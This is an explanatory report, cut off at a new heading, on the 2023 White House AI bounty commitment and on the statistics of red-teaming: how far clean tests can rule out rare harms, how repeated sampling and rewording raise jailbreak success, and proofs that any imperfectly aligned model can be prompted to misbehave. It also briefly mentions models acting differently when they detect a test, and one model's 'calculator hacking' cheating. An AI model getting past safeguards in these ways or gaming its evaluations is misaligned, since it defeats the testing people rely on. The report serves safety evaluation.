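# Can red-teaming find every significant weakness in an AI model? The case for external bounties

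## The 2023 pledge and the terms it uses

In July 2023 seven companies that build large AI models made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. The fourth deals with faults that remain in a model after its developer has tested it. Developers look for such faults largely by red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make an AI system fail or do harm so that the developer can fix the failures. In the full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the companies accepted that an AI system "may continue to have weaknesses and vulnerabilities even after robust red-teaming", and promised to reward outsiders who report what the testing missed. A company can do this through a bounty system, a contest or a prize, or by adding its AI systems to an existing bug bounty, which is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws in its software.

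*White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), a notice from the American digital policy group EPIC, lists the first seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In September 2023 the White House announced eight more: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple signed in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scores how well each company kept its commitments.

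The July 2023 pledge applied only to generative models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", which the text identified as GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2. The best-known systems then in public use were therefore out of scope. The version for the September signatories, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, instead covers any model more powerful than the most advanced one its own maker has produced. The difference matters a good deal for a company some way behind the leaders, which under the July wording could keep releasing models without ever passing the frontier or owing anybody a bounty. Neither version settles whether "current" means the date of signing or the date of each new release. Under the first reading, practically every leading model of 2026 is in scope, while under the second, the July wording covers only a model more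 powerful than everything else on the market.

The fourth commitment contains three claims: weaknesses remain in a model after good testing, outsiders can find some of them, and payment will bring their reports in. They don't all have to be true together. If a fault shows up once in a billion conversations, a weakness remains, but an outsider with a laptop has little hope of finding it. If outsiders find faults easily and post them on social media for the credit, a bounty may change nothing. Evidence for one claim often has no bearing on the next. For example, someone who breaks a released model for fun has shown that a weakness survived the testing and that an outsider could find it, but not whether payment would bring in reports.

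The premise about red-teaming is also imprecise. Because of the word "may", one trivial fault in one system would confirm it, so the claim worth debating is that *significant* weaknesses remain. The pledge sets no standard for "robust", so whenever an outsider finds a serious weakness, a defender of testing can reply that the red-teaming was not robust. A fair test has to start with models that their developers tested thoroughly by the standards of the day, and then look at what weaknesses people found afterwards. The sections below take the three claims in turn, beginning with what testing can prove.

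### How a red-team exercise runs

In this report, a weakness is any property of a model or its safeguards that lets it produce harmful or unintended behaviour. The term covers security flaws, such as one that lets a thief read other customers' conversations, but also problems that involve no break-in, such as a model's tendency to give instructions for poisoning someone. A residual weakness is one still present when testing ends and the company releases the system.

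Red-teaming begins with a choice of which harm to look for, and that choice limits what testers will find. Testers checking whether a chatbot will help swindlers defraud pensioners, for example, are unlikely to discover that it helps with nerve agents. In the first of the pledge's eight commitments, the companies promised to give significant attention to five areas: biological, chemical and radiological risks; cyberattacks; the use of tools, including control of physical systems; a model's capacity to copy itself; and societal harms such as discrimination.

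Next the developer picks the testers and decides what they can access. They might get the same chat window as any customer, a programming interface through which they can send thousands of messages automatically, or a version of the model without some of its protections. The terms of access also depend on who is testing. On its transparency page, last updated in July 2026, Anthropic says it runs internal evaluations on its own infrastructure, while outside evaluators connect through the programming interface, with settings that prevent the content from being stored where they are eligible.

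Then the testers attack the model. A tester might ask for a script to talk a widow out of her savings, get a refusal, and try again while posing as a novelist or a bank's fraud trainer. Someone then has to score the answers and judge whether a vague outline of a scam counts as a failure, or only a script that a criminal could use right away. Two scorers with different thresholds can get different results from identical transcripts.

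The developer then tries to fix the weaknesses the testers found. It may train the model further to refuse harmful requests, add a filter, limit who has access, or monitor use more closely. Together, these measures are the model's safeguards. Anthropic, for example, describes working with Thorn, a child-protection organisation, whose experts explained the signals that often appear in grooming. The company used their advice to update its filters and usage policy, adjust its models, and extend the tests for later models.

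The last step is the retest. A good retest includes new attacks as well as the old ones, because a repair may block the exact words of an attack but not similar attacks. In principle the cycle can repeat many times, but at some point the company stops and releases the model, often in stages. Anthropic typically releases a model to employees first, then to selected customers, then to everyone.

### Who does the testing

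Employees who red-team their own company's model know how the system works, can test it long before release, and can talk directly to the people who will fix it. Hired outside testers bring knowledge that the company lacks. Anthropic, for instance, works with the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. But the company still agrees to their involvement and decides what access they get. Uninvited outsiders are everybody else, from academics and hobbyists to criminals. They choose their own targets and methods, usually have only the access an ordinary customer has, and don't have to report what they find to the company.

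The pledge covers hired and uninvited outsiders in separate commitments. In the first, the companies promised "internal and external" red-teaming that draws on independent experts. The fourth therefore assumes that weaknesses may survive the work of both staff and invited experts, and that people whom nobody picked may still catch some of them. This is a stronger premise than that a company cannot assess its own work.

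### Jailbreaks, classifiers, bounties and disclosure

Jailbreaks make up much of what both kinds of outsider look for. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, such as the novelist's disguise in the example above. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, while a narrow one unlocks only a specific behaviour.

One common defence is a classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on artificial examples, which it generates from a list of rules in ordinary language. The newer version also uses signals from inside the model as it works. In July 2026 the company reported that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak against that version. This claim covers only universal jailbreaks, so it would still be true if outsiders had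 found dozens of narrow ones.

A bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reports of weaknesses that meet published conditions. The conditions specify which systems and which kinds of weakness qualify, who may take part, and how severe a finding must be. The company has to check each report, reproduce it and rank it against the others, a process called triage. A contest differs mainly in having a closing date.

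In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a weakness privately first and publishes it after a fix or an agreed delay. The signatories used the older phrase "responsible disclosure" for what they meant to reward, which suggests that they did not intend to pay finders who go straight to the press. Companies can set up private reporting separately from rewards. Anthropic has an email address for jailbreaks and other safety concerns, which lets users report privately whether or not they are paid.

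### How loosely the companies worded it

The fourth commitment specifies almost none of those conditions. It sets no minimum payment, list of weaknesses that a bounty must cover, rule on who may take part, or deadline for a reply. It also does not commit the companies to fixing what outsiders report. The White House's September announcement mentioned a reporting mechanism through which issues could be "found and fixed quickly", but its summary of the commitment referred only to "facilitating" discovery and reporting, and not to payment.

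Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed companies for the project AI Lab Watch, said in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the pledge, that a bug bounty that leaves out many problems with models still arguably complies. The commitment's wording supports this. The phrase "such as unsafe behaviors" applies to the option of new bounties, contests and prizes. The alternative that follows, adding AI systems to an existing bug bounty, does not mention unsafe behaviour. A company could thus pay for conventional security flaws in the software around its chatbot, pay nothing for jailbreaks, and still claim to have kept its word. Transformer reported that several large signatories had set up their programmes in roughly this way by mid-2024. The same article treats OpenAI's exclusion of model problems as a broken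 promise, so even critics of the companies could not easily agree on what counted as a breach.

Wang and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they tried to score companies against the pledge. They split its eight commitments into thirty yes-or-no items, searched for public evidence up to the end of 2024, and had two people independently score each of the sixteen companies. The scorers disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 judgements, largely because the wording was ambiguous. The average score for outside reporting was 34.4 per cent, among the lowest for any commitment, and eight companies scored zero.

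That figure makes the companies look somewhat worse than they would if judged by the pledge's wording. The researchers scored a new bounty and an extended bug bounty as separate items, but the "or" means that a company needs only one of them. An average of 34.4 per cent across sixteen companies and two items equals eleven points out of thirty-two. Eight companies scored above zero, so each must have had public evidence of at least one option, and three of both. Half the signatories therefore visibly complied with the pledge as worded. A zero for the other half means only that the researchers found no public evidence, which the companies had never promised to publish except in the commitment on public reporting. I don't think this is much of a defence, though, because the wording requires so little.

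### Its standing in 2026

As of 2026, no agency has ever enforced the pledge. Wang and colleagues point out that the government set up no mechanism to monitor the companies, and voluntary measures carry no penalties. It is less clear whether the pledge is still in effect as a promise. The companies intended it to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Congress has not passed such regulations. California has a law on frontier AI, SB 53, for which Anthropic maintains a compliance framework, but nothing in the pledge indicates whether a state law would end it. The Trump administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues note that this did not undo the companies' commitments. The White House page announcing the September signatories is now archived under the label "frozen in time".

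The link between the pledge and bounties has weakened at Anthropic, one of the signatories. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* reports a finding by The Midas Project, a watchdog group, that the company had deleted several of the 2023 promises from its transparency pages. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied that the company still intended to honour them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Anthropic's page of July 2026 still describes bounties for weaknesses in its classifiers and for security flaws, but it links them to a G7 international code of conduct and an industry alliance.

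The federal government has meanwhile turned to two newer voluntary arrangements. One is a framework for government review of frontier models, which supports an executive order of 2 June 2026. The administration had not published the framework by 9 September, when ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to release it. The other is an accord that President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. All of those companies except xAI had also signed the 2023 pledge.

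The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the accord's four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the rest. None of the four is a bounty, and the company hires the outsider. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found that the parties had announced no means of enforcing it. The signatories left open the possibility of putting the steps into law later, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. In early December the six companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month. According to Stan (2026), in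 *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, that agreement is voluntary too, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

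## What a red-team test with no failures proves

The best result a red team can report to a developer is that it attacked a model many times and never got a harmful answer. This null result fits a perfectly safe model, but also one whose failures are rare enough that the testers missed them by chance. Simple statistics show how rare those failures would have to be.

### The zero-failure formula

A trial is one attempt, in which a tester sends one prompt and scores one answer. The harm rate, p, is the probability that one trial of a stated kind produces a harmful output, so the probability that it produces no harmful output is 1 − p. If p is the same for every trial and no trial affects another, the probability that n trials in a row produce no harmful output is (1 − p)ⁿ.

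AdvBench is a widely used public set of 520 harmful requests. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 trials on average has a 59.4 per cent chance (0.999⁵²⁰) of passing it without a single failure. On average, such a model would give only about half a harmful answer per 520 trials.

The same formula can be used to find which failure rates a clean test rules out. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate at which a clean result would have had less than a 5 per cent chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. Because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the highest rate not ruled out is about 3/n. Doctors know this as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who were claiming zero mortality for their keyhole operations, and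 said it holds for more than 30 patients.

For 520 clean trials the bound is 0.57 per cent, or about one in 174. This is consistent with the 59.4 per cent above, because a clean run of AdvBench excludes only harm rates higher than one in 174, and one in 1,000 is lower. The bound is also not an estimate of the true rate, which may be zero. Drug regulators have companies apply the rule of three to side effects that turn up only after a drug's trials have ended, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, warns that the results can be higher than the real frequencies. Similarly, a developer that barely tests its model will get a high bound even if the model is harmless.

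*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to AI testing. The table below, taken from that paper, gives the probability that a model with a given harm rate passes a test of a given size with no failures.

| True harm rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
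| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. A tester would need about 3,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure from a model that fails on one prompt in 1,000.

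### How far a clean result should change anyone's mind

Someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much a clean test should raise their confidence that the model is acceptable. Kaur answers this with two competing hypotheses. Under one, the model has an elevated harm rate, p. Under the other, it has an acceptable rate, which is some fraction r of p. Most of Kaur's examples set r at one half, because a 50 per cent reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. The likelihood ratio compares how probable a clean result is under each hypothesis:

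Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ

The odds that the model is dangerous after the test equal the odds before the test multiplied by Λ. If Λ is 1, the test was worthless because the odds haven't changed. The closer Λ is to zero, the more reassuring the clean result is.

When 520 prompts produce no failures, and the elevated failure rate is one in 1,000 and the acceptable rate one in 2,000, the likelihood ratio Λ is 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should lower the chance of the elevated rate only slightly, from 50 per cent to about 44 per cent. With rates of one in 100 and one in 200, the same result gives a ratio of about 0.07, and the chance of the elevated rate falls from 50 per cent to about 7 per cent.

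Kaur calls the largest factor by which one result can move belief, for a fixed testing budget, its evidential ceiling. Rescoring or regrouping the same answers afterwards cannot raise the ceiling. To reach a chosen ratio τ, a tester needs approximately

n ≥ −ln τ / [p(1 − r)]

trials. The choice of τ depends on the stakes. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as costly as delaying a safe one, and who starts from even odds. This regulator needs a τ of 0.01, which takes 915 clean prompts if the elevated rate is one in 100, 9,204 if it is one in 1,000, and 92,097 if it is one in 10,000.

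The same formula also gives the lowest harm rate that a test of a given size can check for. If nobody can run more than 100,000 independent trials, and a clean result only has to halve the odds of danger, the limit is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 72,000. Below that rate, no benchmark of up to 100,000 trials can certify safety with a clean result, however varied its prompts.

Kaur finds testing useful for common harms. At a harm rate of one in 100, 138 prompts without a failure halve the odds that the model is dangerous, and 458 cut them tenfold. A test of 299 prompts catches a model with that rate 95 per cent of the time, and seven of the eight public prompt sets are at least that large. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. They are much weaker for comparing two models. If one model fails once in 100 trials and another fails half as often, a tester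 needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With AdvBench, the chance is 23 per cent.

For rare harms, the shortfall is very large. A tenfold cut in the odds requires about 46,000 clean prompts if the failure rate is one in 10,000, and about 460,000 if it is one in 100,000. Kaur does not claim that help with chemical or biological weapons falls in this range, because the true rates are disputed and mostly unmeasured. This seriously limits the formula's usefulness, since the required test size depends on a rate that testers don't know.

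The exact limit also depends on Kaur's assumptions. If the acceptable rate is zero instead of half the elevated one, half as many trials are needed. The ceiling of 100,000 trials is a judgement about cost, and some developers can already exceed it. OpenAI researchers, for example, have analysed about 1.3 million conversations in a study discussed below. With that many independent trials, the limit would fall to around one in a million. Cheaper testing therefore lowers the limit, but each tenfold drop in the harm rate still requires ten times as many trials.

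Kaur finds that in a test of 520 prompts, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure whenever the elevated failure rate exceeds about 1.3 in 1,000. Between that rate and about 2.7 in 1,000, the two results support opposite hypotheses. Above 2.7 in 1,000, even one failure in 520 trials favors the safer hypothesis, because a dangerous model should have failed more often. This comparison applies only to failure rates. If the question is whether a model can produce a certain dangerous output at all, one failure that others can reproduce practically settles it, while a clean result from any feasible number of prompts provides almost no evidence.

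### The precedent in safety-critical software

Engineers ran into the same limit decades ago with software for aircraft, where some equipment had to fail less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a long run without failure could show about such a program. They assumed that failures arrive at random at a constant but unknown rate, and that the observer starts with no opinion about that rate. After a time t₀ without failure, the probability of surviving a further time t is then

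t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a thousand hours without failure supports only even odds of another thousand. An observer with no prior opinion would have to watch the program run without failure for a billion hours, about 114,000 years, to have even odds that it will run for another billion.

An observer can have other grounds for confidence, such as a simple design or a good record with similar products. But Littlewood and Strigini showed how strong those grounds must be. Someone who tests a program for a thousand hours without a failure and concludes that it will probably run for a million must essentially have believed so before the test began. Confidence in ultra-reliable software therefore comes mostly from prior belief, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that anyone had good enough evidence for beliefs that strong.

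They also explained why each round of testing and fixing tends to help less than the last. Testers tend to find the most frequent faults first, so the remaining faults are rare, and removing them improves reliability very little. In their data from one command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and developers can be confident that it hasn't only after another long run without failure. A developer who retrains a model after every red-team exercise has the same problem, because the earlier clean results came from a slightly different model.

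Eighteen years later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by their argument but objected to readers who had taken a fixed numerical limit from it. What testing can establish depends on the system and the budget, and faster computers had made far longer simulated tests practical. With longer tests, the doubt is whether the test set-up is realistic and whether the judge of the answers can be trusted. In AI testing, that judge is the person or model that scores each answer. If it consistently fails to recognise one kind of harmful answer, no number of extra trials will reveal that kind.

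### What counts as one trial

This arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent, but they rarely are. Benchmarks typically contain many variants of a modest number of templates. A model that refuses one variant will probably refuse others from the same template, so the tenth variant adds much less information than the first.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between answers within a family. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With families of 25 and a correlation of just 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then have an effective sample size of about 153, and the rule of three would give a bound of roughly 2 per cent instead of 0.57. The family size and correlation here are illustrations, not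 measurements of AdvBench. Kaur treats using the effective sample size in the rule of three as a rough guide, and prefers to model the correlation itself for exact work.

Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, from July 2023, reports how many test prompts led to a failure, but not how many answers failed. On four of 328 prompts, the model gave an answer judged more harmful than a standard refusal. If each prompt counts as one trial, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the harm rate is 0.33 to 3.09 per cent. However, Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and for one of the four prompts about half of the answers failed. The harm rate per answer matters because users receive answers, but it can't be calculated from the published figures.

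Expert red-teaming is even further from a series of independent trials. An expert might send a model a hundred messages in an afternoon, choosing each one based on the last reply. Kaur counts this as one trial because the messages form a single connected attempt. A second trial means starting again with a different expert, or at least without using anything learned from the first attempt. Counting every message separately would make the test look up to a hundred times larger than it was.

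One red-team campaign can provide as much evidence as thousands of benchmark prompts. Suppose, in Kaur's example, that a team would break a dangerous model in 90 per cent of campaigns and an acceptable one in 10 per cent. If the team doesn't break the model in one campaign, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 divided by 0.9, which divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to reduce the odds as much, if the elevated failure rate were one in 1,000.

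Suppose that another team also breaks dangerous models 90 per cent of the time, but breaks acceptable ones 85 per cent of the time, perhaps because it counts vague and useless answers as successes. When this team fails to break a model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall only by a factor of 1.5. Five failed campaigns in a row would be weaker evidence than one from the team in the previous example. Yet the two teams have the same success rate against dangerous models, which is the figure that red-teamers usually report. The strength of the evidence from a failed campaign depends on how much that rate differs from the team's success rate against acceptable models.

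These percentages are invented, and real ones are hard to measure. To measure the rate against dangerous models, a developer can have the team test a reference model that it knows has the dangerous capability. Kaur notes that developers routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their red teams succeed against them. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, results on the reference model will overstate the team's effectiveness. The rate against acceptable models is even harder to measure, because someone must first establish that a model is acceptable.

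### Rare rates in the hands of an attacker

Even a harm rate of one in 1,000 can matter, because an attacker can keep trying. If someone sends the same harmful request 1,000 times to a model that complies with probability 0.001 each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. The same model would probably have passed AdvBench without a failure.

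Repeated attempts at the same request may not be independent. An average harm rate of one in 1,000 could mean that every request works once in 1,000 attempts, or that one request in 1,000 always works and the others never do. A test that draws a fresh request for each trial cannot distinguish these two models. But in the second case, an attacker gains nothing by repeating one randomly chosen request.

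Real models fall somewhere in between. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each harmful request its own success rate, drawn from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for probabilities. Under this model, the share of requests that have not succeeded after N attempts shrinks as a power of N, which is slower than the simple formula predicts. After trying each request 100 times, the researchers predicted the share that would succeed within 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that one jailbreak technique did worse than another on a single attempt against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. The curve was fitted to one set of requests, and a different set may need a different curve.

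Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of repeated attempts in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They put 313 plainly harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small open models trained to refuse such requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, 1.6 per cent of the requests produced something harmful. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 per cent produced at least one harmful answer. For the most resistant model, Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent. The largest commercial models have extra safeguards and may do much better, so these percentages don't carry over to them. But benchmarks that test only one answer per prompt, as many do, can miss many requests that would produce a harmful answer if repeated.

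Innocent rewording can change the failure rate even more than persistence. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times, without asking it to make the requests deceptive. In one case, the estimated chance that Llama-3.1-8B would explain how to spread xenophobic attitudes was about one in eight million for the original wording and 28 per cent for the most effective paraphrase. A tester who used only the original wording would have needed millions of trials to see a failure that a user could trigger by accident.

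High volume has a similar effect even without an attacker. For example, a model that answers a billion requests a day, with a harm rate of one in a million, would produce about 1,000 harmful answers daily. Whether this is significant depends on the harm, since a thousand rude replies would trouble few people, but even one usable recipe for a nerve agent might be unacceptable.

### Forecasting failures from tests without any

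The main reply to this pessimism is that a null result leaves out useful information. Two prompts may both be refused even though one had a one-in-100 chance of getting through and the other a one-in-a-billion chance. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic-led study, proposed measuring those chances and extrapolating from them.

They first estimate each test prompt's elicitation probability, which is how likely the prompt is to produce a specified bad behaviour. This takes either repeated sampling or access to the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible outputs. They convert each probability q into a score, −log(−log q), which spreads out values near zero. They then plot each of the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score higher. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals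 with floods and other rare maxima, gives reason to expect these points to lie near a straight line. They extend the line to forecast how risky the worst prompt in a much larger set will be. For example, they can use the growth in risk from the top 1 per cent of 1,000 prompts to the top 0.1 per cent to predict the worst of 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each one, a version of Claude without the usual training to refuse wrote 100,000 prompts. The researchers then made forecasts from small samples and checked them against the remaining prompts. When they used 900 prompts to predict the riskiest of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent across all the sample sizes they tried. The forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous error, about a third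 of the time, while those from a simpler statistical method were too low 72 per cent of the time.

Even an estimate that may be off by a factor of ten is far more informative than "no failures in 900 prompts". The results do not contradict Kaur, whose limit applies to inferences from a count of zero, because they use more information about each prompt. Angell and colleagues have since made that information easier to collect. They steer a copy of the model towards harmful answers, sample from the copy, and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The technique requires the model's internal weights, so a developer can use it on its own model, but an outsider with only chat access cannot.

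In the experiments of Jones and colleagues, however, the larger set of prompts was at most a thousand times the size of the smaller one, and both came from the same source. They mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence per substance, because measuring every useful answer would have been impractical. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers, they correctly forecast in 75 per cent of cases whether any prompt would work more than half the time. They suggest the trend should extend to billions of prompts, though they could not check this.

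*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tried the method on more natural prompts, taken from real users and marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chats. The paper measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from very small to medium-sized. In one example, chosen to show a large error, the forecast was nearly two orders of magnitude too low on the method's own scale.

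They trace such errors to two causes. The points may not continue in a straight line, which can make the forecast too high or too low. Or the test set may lack a rare kind of prompt that real users send, so the line describes only the ordinary prompts and the forecast is too low. Better statistics cannot fix the second problem if a model's behaviour on common prompts is only weakly related to its behaviour on rare ones. The two researchers instead retrain the model to make its failures easier to forecast. In a toy game where a model had to guard a password, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60.

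A developer with many users can reduce the mismatch by testing on what people actually send. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes real conversations with an older model, has the new model write the next reply, and counts the misbehaviour. Across three releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was a form of cheating the company calls "calculator hacking", which was 21 times as common as predicted. On the study's main statistical test, the method did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's, though it did better on most of the behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

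The study set its threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour at about 0.003 per cent, or 30 in a million, which is also the bound that the rule of three gives for 100,000 clean conversations. That threshold is adequate for a chatbot's minor faults, but not for a harm that matters even if it happens once, and the researchers still consider stress tests crucial for rare and severe risks. Unlike ordinary users, attackers also look for whatever the last test left out. Jones and colleagues assumed that attackers do not adapt to the model. If someone invents a new type of jailbreak after release, the test set will have contained no prompts of that kind, and Schwarzer and Niekum found that forecasts come out too low in that situation.

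## Whether complete testing is impossible in principle

Forecasts based on one set of prompts can fail on prompts of a different kind. To rule out such failures, a developer would have to test every possible prompt or prove in some other way that none of them causes harm. Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that program testing can be used to "show the presence of bugs, but never to ...".

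Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist, drew this conclusion from a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-digit binary numbers. Each multiplication took only tens of microseconds, but there were 2⁵⁴ possible ones, and testing them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform a negligible fraction of them in its lifetime, but nobody knew which ones, so users needed every one to be right. Testers who treated the circuit as a black box could try only a sample, and might miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra argued that engineers could still show that the circuit worked, but that they had to look inside it and reason from its structure.

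### More prompts than anyone could test

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If its vocabulary has V tokens, there are Vᴸ possible prompts of L tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10⁵⁰ prompts of only ten tokens, and a developer who tested a billion a second would need about 3 × 10³³ years to test them all. Most of these prompts are gibberish, but sensible prompts also become too numerous to test as they get longer. If a writer had just ten sensible choices for each token, there would be 10⁵⁰ sensible prompts of fifty tokens, or two to three sentences. A computer a thousand times faster could only test sensible prompts three tokens longer in the same time.

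Ordinary software has a similar problem with its branches, the points where what a program does next depends on a condition. Symons and Horner argued in *Software Intensive Science* (2014) that the number of routes through a program limits the usual ways of correcting errors. In *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification* (2019), they calculate that a program of 1,000 lines with a two-way branch every ten lines has 2¹⁰⁰ possible routes, or about 10³⁰. In general, a program of M lines with a two-way branch every N lines has 2^(M/N) routes, so doubling its length squares the number.

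*Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) applies this argument to red-teaming. The comparison is loose, because the code that runs a language model performs much the same arithmetic for every prompt and has few branches in the ordinary sense. The main obstacle to complete testing is the number of possible inputs.

Symons and Horner also doubt that sampling can fill the gap, because nobody can guarantee that a program's errors follow a distribution that standard statistics can handle. But the rule of three does not require that guarantee. If testers draw prompts at random from a fixed pool, the failure rate in that pool is well defined, regardless of how the program works internally.

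The counting argument would apply just as well to a model with no weaknesses, so a different kind of proof is needed to show that weaknesses must exist or that some harmful requests must get past a filter. Three groups of researchers have offered such proofs.

### Prompts that revive a rare behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied models that training has made well behaved but not perfectly so. They treat the probabilities a model gives to different texts, P, as a mixture of an ill-behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved one P₊:

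P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the ill-behaved component before anyone types a prompt. Every sentence has a behaviour score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good).

The proof assumes that α is greater than zero and that the ill-behaved component's average score is at most some negative number γ after any prompt. It also assumes that the components stay distinguishable, meaning that in text the ill-behaved component produces, the logarithm of P₋/P₊ grows by more than β per sentence on average, however long the text already is.

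The conclusion is that for any ε above zero, some prompt brings the model's average score below γ + ε. In other words, the model then behaves almost as badly as its ill-behaved component, however small α was. A prompt of this many sentences is enough:

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

The proof depends on how a prompt changes the weights of the two components. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of the ill-behaved one after a prompt s are

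[α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(s) / P₊(s)]

Suppose α is one in a billion and β is 10. Each sentence typical of the ill-behaved component then multiplies the odds of bad behaviour by about 22,000. After two such sentences the odds are roughly one to two, and after three they are more than 10,000 to one in favour. Further training that made α a thousand times smaller would lengthen the required prompt by less than one sentence.

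Wolf and colleagues estimated the quantities for models in the Llama family. Their ranges, 18 to 30 for ln(1/α) and 5 to 20 for β, imply prompts of about one to seven sentences when ε is 0.1. Nobody can extract the real components from a model, so the researchers used a separately trained, ill-behaved model as a stand-in. After a few sentences from the stand-in, Llama 2 13B chat started to misbehave, about as quickly as the theory predicted. But they tested only for disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, which are very different from help with a nerve agent.

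They also proved that some common defences only lengthen the prompt an attacker needs. If the developer samples n answers and shows the user the best one, the attacker needs at most ln(n)/β more sentences. A fixed opening instruction to behave well raises the required length in proportion to the length of the instruction.

The assumption that α is above zero is easy to accept, because language models give almost every string of text some probability. The theorem also assumes that a model divides into two components that stay distinguishable through an arbitrarily long text, which is much less obvious for a real model. Wolf and colleagues call this one of several ways to model the problem and leave more realistic ones to later work. The theorem covers a model without a separate filter, and guarantees only that the next sentence will be bad. A developer could in theory block the attack by limiting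 the length of prompts, though a limit of a few sentences would make most products useless.

### Hidden meanings in permitted text

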